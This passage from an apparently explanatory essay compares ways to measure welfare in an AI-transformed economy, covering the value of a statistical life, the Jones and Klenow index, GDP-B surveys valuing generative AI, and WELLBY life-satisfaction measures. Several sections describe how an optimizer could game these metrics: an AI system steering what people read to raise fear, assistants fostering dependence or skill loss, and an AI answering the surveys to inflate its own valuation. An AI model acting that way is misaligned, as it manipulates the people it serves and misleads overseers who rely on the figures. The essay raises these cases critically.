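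France shows how much the extra ingredients can matter. Jones and Klenow used household surveys from the mid-2000s:

| | United States | France | Effect on France's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 100 | 67 | starts at 67 |
| Consumption as a share of GDP | 90% | 79% | −14% |
| Life expectancy | 77.4 years | 80.1 years | +17% |
| Hours worked per person per year | 877 | 535 | +9% |
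| Inequality of consumption (standard deviation of its logarithm) | 0.54 | 0.42 | +11% |
| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 1,091 | 747 | +13% |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 100 | 92 | |

The effects multiply, and together they raise France from two-thirds of the American level to more than nine-tenths. Poorer countries usually fall further behind the United States. South Africa in 1993 had 16% of American income but only 7% of American welfare, mainly because life expectancy was 61 and consumption was very unequal. GDP was still a fairly good rough guide. Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, its correlation with the index was 0.98, although the median gap between the two was about 35%.

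Jones and Klenow acknowledge that they judge every country by one set of preferences and leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Their index also relies on statistics for real consumption, so it inherits any errors in the deflators. But readers can see which ingredient moved the total and argue about it, which they could not do with a single growth rate inferred from the VSL. *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones* summarizes a 2025 study by Jones, Klenow and Jean-Felix Brouillette that compares Black and White Americans and adds incarceration to the ingredients. In 2022, consumption per person was 16% lower for Black Americans than for White Americans, but welfare was 41% lower.

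### How automation would affect the evidence

Faster, Please! quotes Trammell and Jones as suggesting that if GDP misses some of the benefits of AI, a rising VSL may reflect them. That would require good VSL data, and automation may make the data worse. *The Rising Premium of Life Part 2*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions how many people still do physically dangerous work. If robots took over mining and roofing, economists would have fewer jobs to compare, and the people still in dangerous jobs might be unusually willing to take risks. Economists could instead use what buyers pay for safer cars, but changing methods would create another awkward join like the one at 1980. Self-driving cars might eventually remove much of that evidence too.

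A second problem is that the formula models the economy as one typical person who both works and saves. Suppose a clerk loses her job to an AI system. Her lifetime utility falls by 10%, and because she now has so little money, an extra dollar is worth 80% more to her. Her VSL halves (0.9 ÷ 1.8). The rise in m should offset most of that fall, but the formula's estimate of m comes from the return on Treasury bills, and she may own none. If that return doesn't change, the formula shows her welfare halving. For a shareholder whose income jumps, it overstates the gain. These errors would matter most in something like the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, where nearly all the gains go to the owners of capital.

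People may also become more afraid of death without living any better. Trammell and Jones raise this objection, and mention a loss of belief in heaven and a stronger wish to stay alive for other people's sake as possible reasons. *The Rising Premium of Life Part 2* presents some evidence for this. Health spending per person in rich countries has grown about 13.5-fold since 1950, while income has grown fourfold, and parents have stopped letting children roam the neighbourhood, a precaution that costs no money. But higher incomes could explain much of the spending, and the essay also describes the growth in American overdose deaths as fairly strong evidence against its thesis.

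Expectations about AI could alone change the value people put on survival. Someone who believes that AI will cure ageing by 2040 has a strong reason to stay alive until then and will pay more for safety now. The value of a statistical life (VSL) would rise years before any cure arrived, and even if none ever did.

Interest rates could distort the estimate in a similar way. The return on Treasury bills depends partly on purchases by central banks and by foreign governments that want a safe place for their reserves. If those purchases pushed the return one percentage point further below the rate that matters to households, estimated welfare growth would rise by a point, nearly half of the 2.3% average. The formula would also overstate welfare growth if workers saved more because they feared losing their jobs to AI, which would lower interest rates, and the layoffs never came. Heavy borrowing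 to build data centres may push rates up, but that alone would not make the formula wrong, because savers would respond by putting off spending.

### How to raise the VSL without improving lives

For an optimizer told to raise the VSL, making money less useful might be easier than making people's lives longer and better. The VSL is W divided by m, so it rises whenever m falls faster than W. Suppose a government banned foreign travel, restaurants and most new consumer products. People would have more money left over and little to spend it on except safety. If lifetime utility fell by 10% and the value of an extra dollar by half, the VSL would rise by 80%. Trammell notes that, conversely, a new product that makes extra money much more useful could lower the VSL while making life better.

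Frightening people could also raise the VSL without making anyone safer. A government could publicize every fatal accident, or an AI system that chose what people read could show them more stories about early deaths.

Changing the official estimate would be simplest. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* that taking the median of widely divergent studies creates an illusion of scientific consensus. An agency that can choose which studies to include has considerable control over the result. It can also stop assigning a money value to health benefits. According to Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, the US Environmental Protection Agency will end its longstanding practice of doing so for limits on air pollution.

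Targeting the full formula instead of the raw VSL would block some of these tricks. Printing money raises the VSL in dollars, but it normally also raises interest rates, and the two effects cancel in the formula. But a government can get its central bank to hold interest rates down, as the United States did in the 1940s. Each percentage point by which it held them down would add a point to measured welfare growth, at the expense of people with savings in the bank.

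The Jones and Klenow index has different weaknesses. It assumes everyone has 16 waking hours a day and counts all the time not spent at work as leisure or work in the home. If a laid-off clerk received benefits equal to her old salary, the index would rise, even if she badly wanted to work. The penalty for unequal hours would not prevent this, because in the formula a cut in anyone's working hours always raises the combined value of leisure. A government could also raise the index immediately by shifting money from investment to consumption, which would leave people poorer later.

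## Measure what people would need to be paid to give things up

Someone who uses a free online map every day pays nothing for it, but she would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The least she would take, her willingness to accept (WTA), measures what the map is worth to her without a market price or a deflator. Unlike the value of a statistical life, WTA can also be measured for one product at a time, so researchers can see where a gain comes from.

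Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon University and their co-authors want statisticians to collect such estimates regularly and use them to extend GDP. They call the result GDP-B (B for benefits). Photography illustrates why they think this is necessary. Sales of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 8 million in 2023, according to Brynjolfsson's 2025 conference talk *GDP-B*, while the number of photos people took each year rose from 80 billion in 2000 to 1.6 trillion in 2021. Suppose a household used to pay $200 for a phone and $150 for a camera, and now pays $200 for a phone that does both jobs equally well. Its spending falls by $150 and its consumer surplus rises by the same amount. A good deflator would account for this gain, but as of 2019 most countries made no quality adjustment for smartphones.

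### Paying people to leave Facebook

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) offered American Facebook users money to give up the service for a month. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random between $1 and $1,000. The share of people who refused each sum traces out a demand curve, even though Facebook has no price.

The researchers told participants that they would carry out the choice of one person in every 200, and they paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook for the month. Someone who would need $50 to make up for the loss therefore does best by accepting $60 and refusing $40. The median WTA was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap widely ($32 to $72, and $27 to $52), so this is weak evidence of a fall.

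The team ran similar experiments with students in a Dutch laboratory, where they could make sure people gave up more kinds of goods. They had participants change a password to a random code sealed in an envelope, and they covered phone cameras with tape that broke if peeled off. The median student wanted €536 to go a month without WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and €68 for the phone's cameras. One manufacturer sold a pair of phone cameras outright for €70.

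Hypothetical questions cost as little as 10 cents an answer, so the researchers could ask many more people about whole categories of service. In 2017 the median American internet user said they would need to be paid $17,530 to give up all search engines for a year. The figure was $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps and $322 for all social media.

### How a free good enters the accounts

A new good has no earlier price, so *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2019) uses a solution that the economist John Hicks proposed in 1940. It treats the good as if it had been on sale all along at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. The good's arrival then counts as a price cut. In the earlier example, where buyers spent 24 at a price of 4 and had a surplus of 18, the reservation price is 10. If the good first appeared at a price of 4, GDP would count the 24 and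 GDP-B would add the surplus triangle of 18.

A free good has no market price even after it arrives, so the researchers use the amount people would need to be paid to give it up, known as willingness to accept (WTA). For Facebook, the median WTA across both years was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. To estimate the reservation price, they drew a straight line through the shares of people who refused each offer and extended it to the point where everyone would give up Facebook. That gave a reservation price of about $2,790 a year in 2017 dollars. With 202 million American users, the gain between 2003, before Facebook existed, and 2017 was ½ × (2,790 − 506) × 202 million, or $231 billion. Including this gain would have added 0.11 percentage points a year to growth.

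That line left out the offers of $1 and $1,000, and including them gives a gain of $1,013 billion. A rule of thumb from research on breakfast cereal sets the reservation price at twice the actual price, which would give about $51 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider that rule too conservative for something as novel as Facebook. The estimates vary 20-fold because more than a fifth of participants refused even $1,000 a month, and the data do not show what they would have accepted.

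A simpler version of GDP-B does not use the reservation price. It adds users' total WTA for Facebook in 2017, $102 billion, to that year's GDP of $19.4 trillion, adds nothing for 2003, and deflates both years as usual. By this measure, Facebook contributes 0.05 percentage points a year to growth.

### What generative AI is worth to its users

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven offers: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. The researchers analysed 1,491 responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

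They fitted a logit model, a standard curve for yes-or-no choices, to the logarithm of the offer. In this model,

share of users who refuse = 1 ÷ (1 + (offer ÷ median WTA)^b)

where b, the price coefficient, sets how quickly refusals fall as the offer rises. The mean WTA is the area under this curve. One can picture it as adding up the share of users who would refuse $1, the share who would refuse $2, and so on up to $500, where the researchers stopped. They multiplied the mean by the number of users and by 12 months to get the national total.

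| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 or $2.27 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report two medians for 2025, $3.39 in their table of results and $2.27 in the text, and do not explain the difference. Depending on which figure is used, the median rose 3.4-fold or fivefold by March 2026.

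These sums measure what users gain on top of what they pay. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* points out that a subscriber who gives up a service also stops paying for it. If she pays $20 a month and would need $50 a month on top of that saving to give it up, the service is worth $70 a month to her and her surplus is $50. The researchers compare the $172 billion with worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI tools of about $14 billion in 2025, and conclude that users receive most of the benefit.

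The total is still only about 0.6% of American GDP. It is also far smaller than the $31 trillion that Korinek and McKelvey's method gives for AI output in 2025, a figure that includes business use and training and values every unit at 2023 prices.

A third survey in July 2026 raised the total to $183 billion. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that individual valuations had fallen slightly since March, so the whole increase came from more users. Between July 2025 and March 2026, higher valuations had accounted for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase, more users for $19 billion, and the combination of the two for $5 billion.

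### How much depends on the $500 cap

Half of users would give up AI for a month for $11.48 or less. If every user valued it at $11.48 a month, the annual total would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. Most of the surplus therefore belongs to a minority who value AI very highly, and the surveys provide the least information about them. In March 2026, 12% of respondents refused even $500. If each of them is counted at exactly $500, they contribute $60 to the mean, nearly half of it.

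The published mean and median imply a price coefficient of about 0.41. With any coefficient of 1 or less, the mean is infinite without a cap. At 0.41, doubling a large offer reduces the share who refuse by only about a quarter, so each doubling of the cap adds more to the mean than the last. The figures below for higher caps come from extending the curve that fits the paper's published mean and median, and do not appear in the paper.

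| Highest monthly WTA counted | Mean WTA per month | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $500 (as published) | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $201 | about $280 billion |
| $10,000 | about $900 | about $1.3 trillion |

The curve probably overstates how many users would refuse high offers, since it implies that 17.5% would refuse $500 but only 12% did. If no more than 12% would refuse any larger offer, raising the cap to $1,000 could add at most $60 to the published mean, bringing the total to no more than $255 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, which is fair if the high valuations are real. But the $172 billion estimate counts surplus only up to $500 a month per person, so it depends on the cap they chose.

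The cap may also have inflated the reported growth. Collis attributes the same $98 average to a survey of 2,000 users at the end of 2024, in which the highest offer was $400. He used it to estimate the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes from an article he wrote with Brynjolfsson. The refusal rates on his slides give an average of $98 if one joins the points with straight lines and stops at $400. If the $98 for July 2025 is the same number, it was calculated with a lower cap than the $124.50 for 2026. Raising that cap to $500 would add at most $12, nearly half of the reported increase in the mean.

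The count of users raises a similar problem. The July 2025 total uses an early 2025 survey in which 48% of adults used generative AI, but the share had reached 55% by August. Using 55% would raise the July total to about $133 billion and reduce the growth between July 2025 and March 2026 from 48% to 29%. The March total also uses an old rate, from late 2025, so the true growth could be higher than 29%.

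### Answers without consequences

Nobody in the AI surveys stood to lose a chatbot or receive any money. People may answer such questions differently from real offers, a problem economists call hypothetical bias. Economists often worry that this bias inflates valuations, since people can name a high price without consequence. For Facebook, however, Collis reports that valuations with real stakes were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. The 2017 results show the same pattern. The median person in the hypothetical survey wanted $322 to give up all social media for a year, while the median user in the experiment with real stakes wanted a monthly payment equivalent to $453 a year to give up Facebook alone.

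It is unclear which way the bias runs for AI. Surveys have also given very different results. In a December 2024 sample of 502 people, the median WTA for all generative AI tools was $0.52 a month. Another project surveyed about 33,000 people on hundreds of goods in December 2024 and March 2025. Its preliminary results, presented in Brynjolfsson's talk, put the median for ChatGPT alone at $25.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that any bias is likely to affect every wave, so changes over time are more reliable than levels. That is reasonable for a familiar service such as email but less convincing for AI, because many people in 2025 had barely used it and may have since become better at judging what they would miss.

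### Being paid to leave and paying to stay

Researchers could instead ask about willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would pay to have the free service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define WTP and willingness to accept (WTA) using the least a person must spend on purchases to reach a given level of welfare. WTA is the extra spending she would need to stay as well off as she is now if she lost the service. WTP is the amount she could cut from her spending after gaining the service and still be as well off as she was without it.

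For most goods, the most a person would pay to have something should be close to the least she would accept to give it up. Suppose an AI assistant makes any income go 2% further. Someone with $3,000 a month would pay up to $59 for it, because $2,941 with the assistant is as good as $3,000 without it. She would accept $60 to give it up. If the assistant made her income go twice as far, she would pay up to $1,500 for it and demand $3,000 to give it up. By this reasoning, a wide gap should appear only for things that matter enormously.

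Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, found that people demanded far more to give up Facebook than they would pay to use it. In a 2018 pilot survey, the median user would pay $1 a month to use it but demanded $59 to stop, and nearly half would pay nothing. In a larger national survey covering nine platforms, the median amount users would pay was between $5 and $10, while the median amount they demanded to stop was between $88 and $100.

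Part of the gap may come from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, but in many experiments this only doubles the price. Sunstein suggests that some people were protesting at the idea of paying for something they had always had free, and that others regard their time on social media as wasted. People asked what they would pay also think of other uses for the money, while people asked what they would accept may not. In an earlier article, *Valuing Facebook* (2019), he warned that a high WTA could be a protest too. He also discusses experiments in which people felt better after leaving Facebook yet still demanded payment to stay away.

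Brynjolfsson and colleagues defend WTA as the right measure for people who already have access. The theory above supports this, but it also predicts that the choice between WTA and WTP should hardly matter for a service worth a few dollars a month. If the gap between the two were as wide for AI as it is for Facebook, a WTP estimate would be a small fraction of $172 billion. About a quarter of respondents in March 2026 had a paid subscription, some through an employer, so at least some users will pay real money.

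Both measures also depend on what people own. A clerk who once would have refused $100 to go a month without AI may accept $20 after losing her job. Measured surplus would then fall even if AI had become more useful to her. Statisticians could give more weight to a poor person's dollar, but someone would have to choose the weights.

### Why surpluses do not add up

Suppose a woman uses two AI assistants that do exactly the same things. She would give up either one for $0, because she could use the other, but she would want $100 to lose both. Researchers who asked her about each assistant separately and added her answers would value the pair at $0. The same method overstates the value of goods that people use together. If she owns a phone only to use a messaging app that works on nothing else, she might want $100 to lose either one. Adding those answers gives $200, but she would want only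 $100 to lose both.

Adding up single-product surveys can make progress look like decline. While only one assistant exists, its surplus is $100. When an identical rival launches, the measured total falls to $0, even though nobody is worse off. This happens because people would need no payment to give up either assistant if they could keep the other.

WTA depends heavily on the available alternatives. In the Dutch experiment, 71% of students used Skype, but the median WTA for it was €0.18 a month, probably because other services offered similar calls. The €536 for WhatsApp is what one student would need to leave while everyone else stayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the loss would be much smaller if a whole community could move to another service together.

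Asking about a whole category accounts for substitution between the products within it, and the AI question does this by covering every tool at once. But categories can also replace one another, as when someone asks a chatbot a question she would once have typed into a search engine. In his talk, Brynjolfsson adds up the surplus from 24 digital categories and gets $900 a month, or about 18% of average American income. He notes that this sum allows for substitution within categories but not across them.

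The medians for the eight categories in the 2017 survey add up to $32,252 a year, about three times Brynjolfsson's total for a third as many categories. The 2017 survey asked about losing each service for a year instead of a month, which may explain some of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were somewhat reassured that their sum was close to an estimate of digital surplus by another method. But neither sum shows what people would need if they lost all these services at once. Measuring that would require asking about the whole bundle, and few people could give a sensible answer about life without search, email, maps and messaging.

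### How to raise WTA without helping people

Willingness to accept (WTA) measures how much better life is with a service than without it. An optimizer can raise WTA by improving the service or by making life without it worse.

Suppose the letters a man writes with an AI assistant are worth $60 a month to him, and the letters he could write without it are worth $50. His WTA for the assistant is $10 a month. After two years of relying on it, the letters he could write alone would be worth only $20, so his WTA has risen to $40 although the letters he sends are no better. A system optimizing for WTA would choose an assistant that did his writing over one that taught him to write.

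Emotional dependence could have the same effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly varied how far an AI system sought a relationship with its users. Stated intentions to seek AI companionship in future were 5.8 percentage points higher among people who used the relationship-seeking versions. They were also higher among people who felt more distress at being separated from the AI, though this is only a correlation. The experiment did not measure WTA, but people distressed by separation would presumably demand more to give up their companion for a month. In Brynjolfsson's preliminary data on ordinary goods, cigarettes have a very low median valuation across the population but a high mean, because smokers would need a lot of money to go without.

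Removing alternatives is an even easier way to raise the measured total. In the example of the two identical assistants, banning one would raise it from $0 to $100. If a government closed its telephone helplines and let people claim benefits only through a chatbot, their WTA for the chatbot would include the value of the benefits. A company could stop users from taking their saved conversations to a rival. Employers could require staff to use AI, so that a month without it would mean losing a month's pay. Nearly half of the respondents in March 2026 used AI for work, and their median valuation was about $9 higher than that of otherwise similar users who did not.

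An AI system might also be able to influence the survey. Brynjolfsson reports that some human respondents already use language models to answer questions. His team has tested simulated respondents, whose median valuations of Facebook were not significantly different from those of real people, and he proposes using them to make surveys larger and cheaper. If the same system, or a copy of it, both answered the survey and tried to raise the result, the number could rise without anyone being better off.

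### What the proponents reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some goods lock people in, harm others, or harm their own users in ways those users don't fully appreciate, but point out that GDP doesn't account for these problems either. It counts a packet of cigarettes at full price whether or not the smoker wishes he could quit. Experimenters can at least study such effects by telling participants about possible harms or by changing how long they must do without the service. People needed to be paid 2.7 times as much to give up Facebook for two weeks as for one, and 4.5 times as much for a month. If they had mainly feared a few days of withdrawal, the later weeks should have added much less. This is some evidence against a simple addiction explanation, but it doesn't show whether people depend on Facebook because they have lost skills or because the alternatives have disappeared.

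Brynjolfsson also describes a study of 40,000 people in 13 countries, run with Facebook's owner, Meta. About 400 participants took money to deactivate their accounts. Two years later, 92.7% of them were active on Facebook, compared with 92.9% of everyone else. They may have come back because they valued it, or because their friends were still there. His team has begun to list the hidden harms of free services, and he cites research by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control. A future version of GDP-B could subtract such harms, but someone would first have to decide which uses people would reject on reflection.

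Brynjolfsson and Collis both recommend reporting GDP-B in a dashboard, alongside other indicators, and their co-author Kevin Fox argues in UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* that statistical offices can add it without abandoning the standard accounts. For free services, this seems clearly better than recording their direct value as zero. As Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it, "it is better to be approximately correct than precisely wrong." But their case for trusting changes in the estimates more than their levels assumes that the errors stay roughly constant. If companies or governments began to compete on WTA, dependence and lock-in would grow from one survey to the next, and the accounts would record them as growth in welfare.

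## Ask people how their lives are going

The amount a person would accept to give up a service depends partly on how much money she has. Researchers can avoid measuring welfare in money by asking people to rate their own lives. The economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve argue that governments should judge policy mainly by its effect on those ratings. This method requires no prices or deflator, and a cleaner's 6 out of 10 counts as much as a shareholder's. People also decide what to take into account, so a rating can reflect a bad marriage or a quiet street as easily as a pay rise.

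The ratings predict behaviour too. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022) analysed about 700,000 observations that followed the same people over time in three countries. People who gave their job, neighbourhood or partner a low rating were more likely to leave, and a single rating predicted such moves better than a set of economic and social variables. A British MP said in a parliamentary exchange, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), that wellbeing also predicts European elections better than the usual economic measures.

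Ratings sometimes move differently from GDP. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) reports that British life satisfaction broadly followed GDP per head before the pandemic and then diverged sharply. The World Wellbeing Movement (2025) states that Britons were still less satisfied with their lives in mid-2025 than before the pandemic.

### Satisfaction, feeling and purpose

Since 2011, the ONS has asked a large sample of Britons four questions, which HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) uses as its standard measures. The first is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" The others ask how far people feel that the things they do are worthwhile, how happy they felt yesterday, and how anxious they felt yesterday. People answer each on a scale from 0 to 10.

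The same person can give very different answers to different questions about wellbeing. The mother of a newborn might rate her happiness yesterday at 4 and how worthwhile her life is at 9. A single question about yesterday also measures feelings crudely, and time-use surveys can do better by recording them through the day. Policy analysts mostly use life satisfaction, because people sum up everything at once when they rate it.

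Tyler VanderWeele, an epidemiologist at Harvard, prefers to ask about the parts of a life separately. He defines flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including their surroundings. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) lists the six domains of his scale: happiness and satisfaction, physical and mental health, sense of purpose, character, relationships, and financial security. VanderWeele treats the first five as good in themselves and financial security as a means of keeping them. Each domain has two questions, again scored from 0 to 10, and the overall score is the average of all twelve.

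The Global Flourishing Study, which VanderWeele helps to lead, published its first results in 2025 from more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest, even though Japan is much richer.

Averaging answers across domains makes the result depend on how many questions each domain gets. Suppose a clerk loses her job to an AI system and both her answers about purpose fall by four points, while a generous state payment raises both her answers about money by four points. Her average does not change. A single question lets each respondent weigh the domains herself, and Helliwell et al. (2026) defend that approach in *Why single-item measures of wellbeing are best*. But an analyst who sees a score of 6 can't tell whether the trouble is money or loneliness.

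### Life satisfaction in pounds

A WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. British officials use it in appraisal, when they compare the costs and benefits of a proposal before ministers approve it. As HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) explains, officials look at statistical relationships between life satisfaction and the things that might affect it. They do not ask people how much a new park has improved their lives.

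Analysts convert an effect into money by multiplying the change in life satisfaction by the number of people affected, the number of years it lasts, and £13,000. HM Treasury gives the example of a trial in which a policy raised participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years. The benefit is 0.2 × £13,000, or £2,600 per person per year.

The £13,000 is in 2019 prices and has a range of £10,000 to £16,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the bottom of the range is meant to be consistent with the value officials already put on a year of good health, while the top comes from research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction. Officials therefore still use money values to set the exchange rate, but they apply the same rate to everyone, so a point of life satisfaction counts equally for rich and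 poor people.

The Treasury has not replaced the figure. In June 2026, an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She pointed to the 2021 version and announced no new one. *What is WELLBY?*, by CIMSPA, a British professional body for sport, puts the values now in use at around £15,000, adjusted for inflation.

Anglian Water, an English water company, commissioned a study that matched survey answers to records of floods. HM Treasury applied the WELLBY method to the results and valued the harm from sewage flooding a home at £145,220. An earlier survey, which asked customers what they would pay to reduce the risk, had produced a figure of £101,500. The Treasury suggests that the gap may arise because the first method uses floods that people lived through, while customers in the earlier survey had to imagine one. The study acknowledges that unobserved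 differences between the households could explain part of its result.

Life satisfaction surveys also capture a harm of unemployment that most of the money measures miss. Unemployed people are less satisfied than people in work, even after adjusting for their lower income. The laid-off clerk on full benefits would raise the Jones and Klenow index, which counts her free time as a gain, but would probably lower average life satisfaction. If automation put a million people out of work and each lost half a point of life satisfaction beyond the effect of lower pay, the loss would be 500,000 WELLBYs a year, valued at £6.5 billion.

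The method works badly for small or brief benefits. HM Treasury has little confidence in estimates for something like a few extra trips to the cinema, and warns that a survey will miss a one-off event unless people answer it very soon afterwards. Many free digital services may each offer a benefit too small to show up in a life rating, even if their combined benefit matters.

Adding up WELLBYs also requires assuming that a move from 3 to 4 in life satisfaction is worth as much as a move from 7 to 8, and that a point means the same to everyone. HM Treasury acknowledges both assumptions, which critics reject.

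### What the numbers stand for

Kaiser and Lepinteur, in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025), set out three doubts about answer scales. The question may not capture what researchers want to measure, one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's, and the steps between the numbers may not be equal. The last of these can reverse a comparison. Suppose two groups rate their lives as low, middle or high:

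| | Low | Middle | High | Average, scored 0, 1, 2 | Average, scored 0, 1.8, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Group B | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.10 | 1.34 |

B is ahead if the steps between ratings are equal, but we can't tell from the answers whether "middle" lies halfway between the other two. If moving from low to middle matters far more than moving from middle to high, "middle" might score 1.8, which would put A ahead. A and B tie when "middle" scores 1.33, which makes the first step worth twice the second.

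In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this problem undermines much of happiness research. They showed that in each of nine prominent areas of the field, a plausible change in the assumed spread of happiness could reverse the standard finding. Choosing better scores for the categories doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who give the same answer can differ in how happy they are. The fifth of group A who answer "high" might be ecstatic, while the people in group B who answer "high" are merely pleased.

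Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik replied in 2020 with a simple test for the scoring problem. The test divides the scale at each step and compares the share of each group above that point. In the example, 80% of A and 70% of B are above "low", but 20% of A and 40% of B reach "high". Each group leads at one point, so which group ranks higher depends on the scoring. If B's shares had been 20%, 40% and 40%, from lowest category to highest, B would have tied with A at the first point and led at the second, and no scoring that keeps the categories in order could have put A ahead.

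For differences within a category, Kaiser and Vendrik argued that a reversal requires people to use the scale very unevenly, and the evidence suggests they use it fairly evenly. In German survey data, they found reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables. Kaiser and Oswald later found that the chance that someone leaves a job or a partner falls in nearly a straight line as the rating rises. This supports their view and is good evidence that the steps on the scale are even, though steps with equal effects on leaving need not be equal in welfare. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that publishes guidelines for these surveys, has reviewed the dispute and sides with the defenders.

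The replies are convincing about the direction of large effects, such as the harm from unemployment. They offer less support for the WELLBY, which also needs the sizes of effects to be right. A programme that lifts 500 people from 3 to 4 on the scale produces 500 WELLBYs a year, and so does one that lifts another 500 from 7 to 8. If the step from 3 to 4 is worth twice the step from 7 to 8, the first programme does twice as much good, but both would get the same score in an appraisal.

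### Correcting for how people use the scale

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) addressed the doubt about comparing one person's rating with another's. They asked 3,358 people in an online sample to rate their lives on a slider from 0 to 100 and to answer calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some of these asked how dark a circle was. If two people see the same circle and one answers 60 while the other answers 70, they probably use the slider differently.

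Each person's answers were close to a shifted and stretched version of everyone else's. Suppose the average respondent rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80. Ann, who avoids the ends of the scale, rates them 35, 50 and 65. Ben, who rates everything generously, rates them 30, 60 and 90. If Ann rates her life 65 and Ben rates his 90, both answers correspond to 80 on the average respondent's scale.

People differed widely in both habits. About three-fifths of the variation was general, meaning it appeared across questions on different subjects, and this is the part that circles can correct. Correcting it barely changed the links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, but it did change several of the links for anxiety. Estimates of inequality changed most. The variance of wellbeing across people fell by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues adjusted for both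 scale use and random error in the answers.

They also checked the method against facts. People reported their height and weight in ordinary units and on the 0 to 100 slider, and the correction brought the two sets of answers closer together.

The correction assumes that people perceive the calibration questions in the same way, as Kaiser (2026) notes in comments on the paper. With only a few calibration questions, the corrected score for any one person is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues estimate averages and other group statistics. An evaluator for The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, doubted how well the method would perform with only two or three such questions, the most that a large survey could usually fit.

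Benjamin and his co-author Miles Kimball spoke about the work at a workshop in March 2026. According to the outline from The Unjournal, which organized the workshop, the work shows that changes in wellbeing may be more comparable than levels. This would help governments, which mostly want to know whether things are getting better. But when the researchers questioned people again about seven weeks later, only about half of the variation in the shift had persisted, although nearly 90% of the variation in the stretch had. Random changes of this kind average out in a large sample, but a change that affects everyone at once does not.

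### Adaptation and changing standards

Richard Easterlin reported in 1974 that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier as the country grew richer. If that pattern holds, an automated economy could produce far more without raising life satisfaction. How to interpret that would depend on why people's ratings of their lives stayed flat.

A woman might rate her life 6 out of 10 in 2026 and still rate it 6 in 2036, after AI has given her free medical advice and a four-day week. She may have enjoyed the change at first and then got used to it, so that she feels no better than before. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation. Alternatively, her standards may have risen, so that she now gives a 6 to a life she would once have rated 8.

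If she has adapted, most of what the machines produce adds little lasting welfare. A government would then do better to focus on harms that people don't get used to, and on whatever makes those harms easier to bear. HM Treasury reports that losing a job is among the worst things for wellbeing, but that people with support from friends and family suffer less. If her standards have risen instead, the survey has missed a gain of two points, worth £26,000 a year at the Treasury's rate.

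Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by asking people whether their lives are better than they used to be. The Wellbeing Research Centre at Oxford describes research that used such answers to adjust for changing frames of reference and found that life satisfaction kept increasing with GDP per head, even in countries as rich as the United States. The result supports the rising-standards explanation over pure adaptation, but it relies on memory, and people who know their country has grown richer may assume their own lives have improved.

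Calibration questions could help with part of this. Benjamin and colleagues point out that a change over time in how someone uses the scale can look like adaptation. If her ratings of her life and of grey circles drift down together, she is probably just using lower numbers. But calibration questions can't detect whether she has come to expect more from life.

People also compare themselves with others. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the owners of capital become far richer than workers. A worker whose pay has not changed might rate her life lower after seeing how shareholders live. If she feels worse, her welfare has fallen on any account that gives weight to feelings, even though she can still buy everything she could before. The Treasury's money values leave out such comparisons with others.

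### Gaming a wellbeing survey

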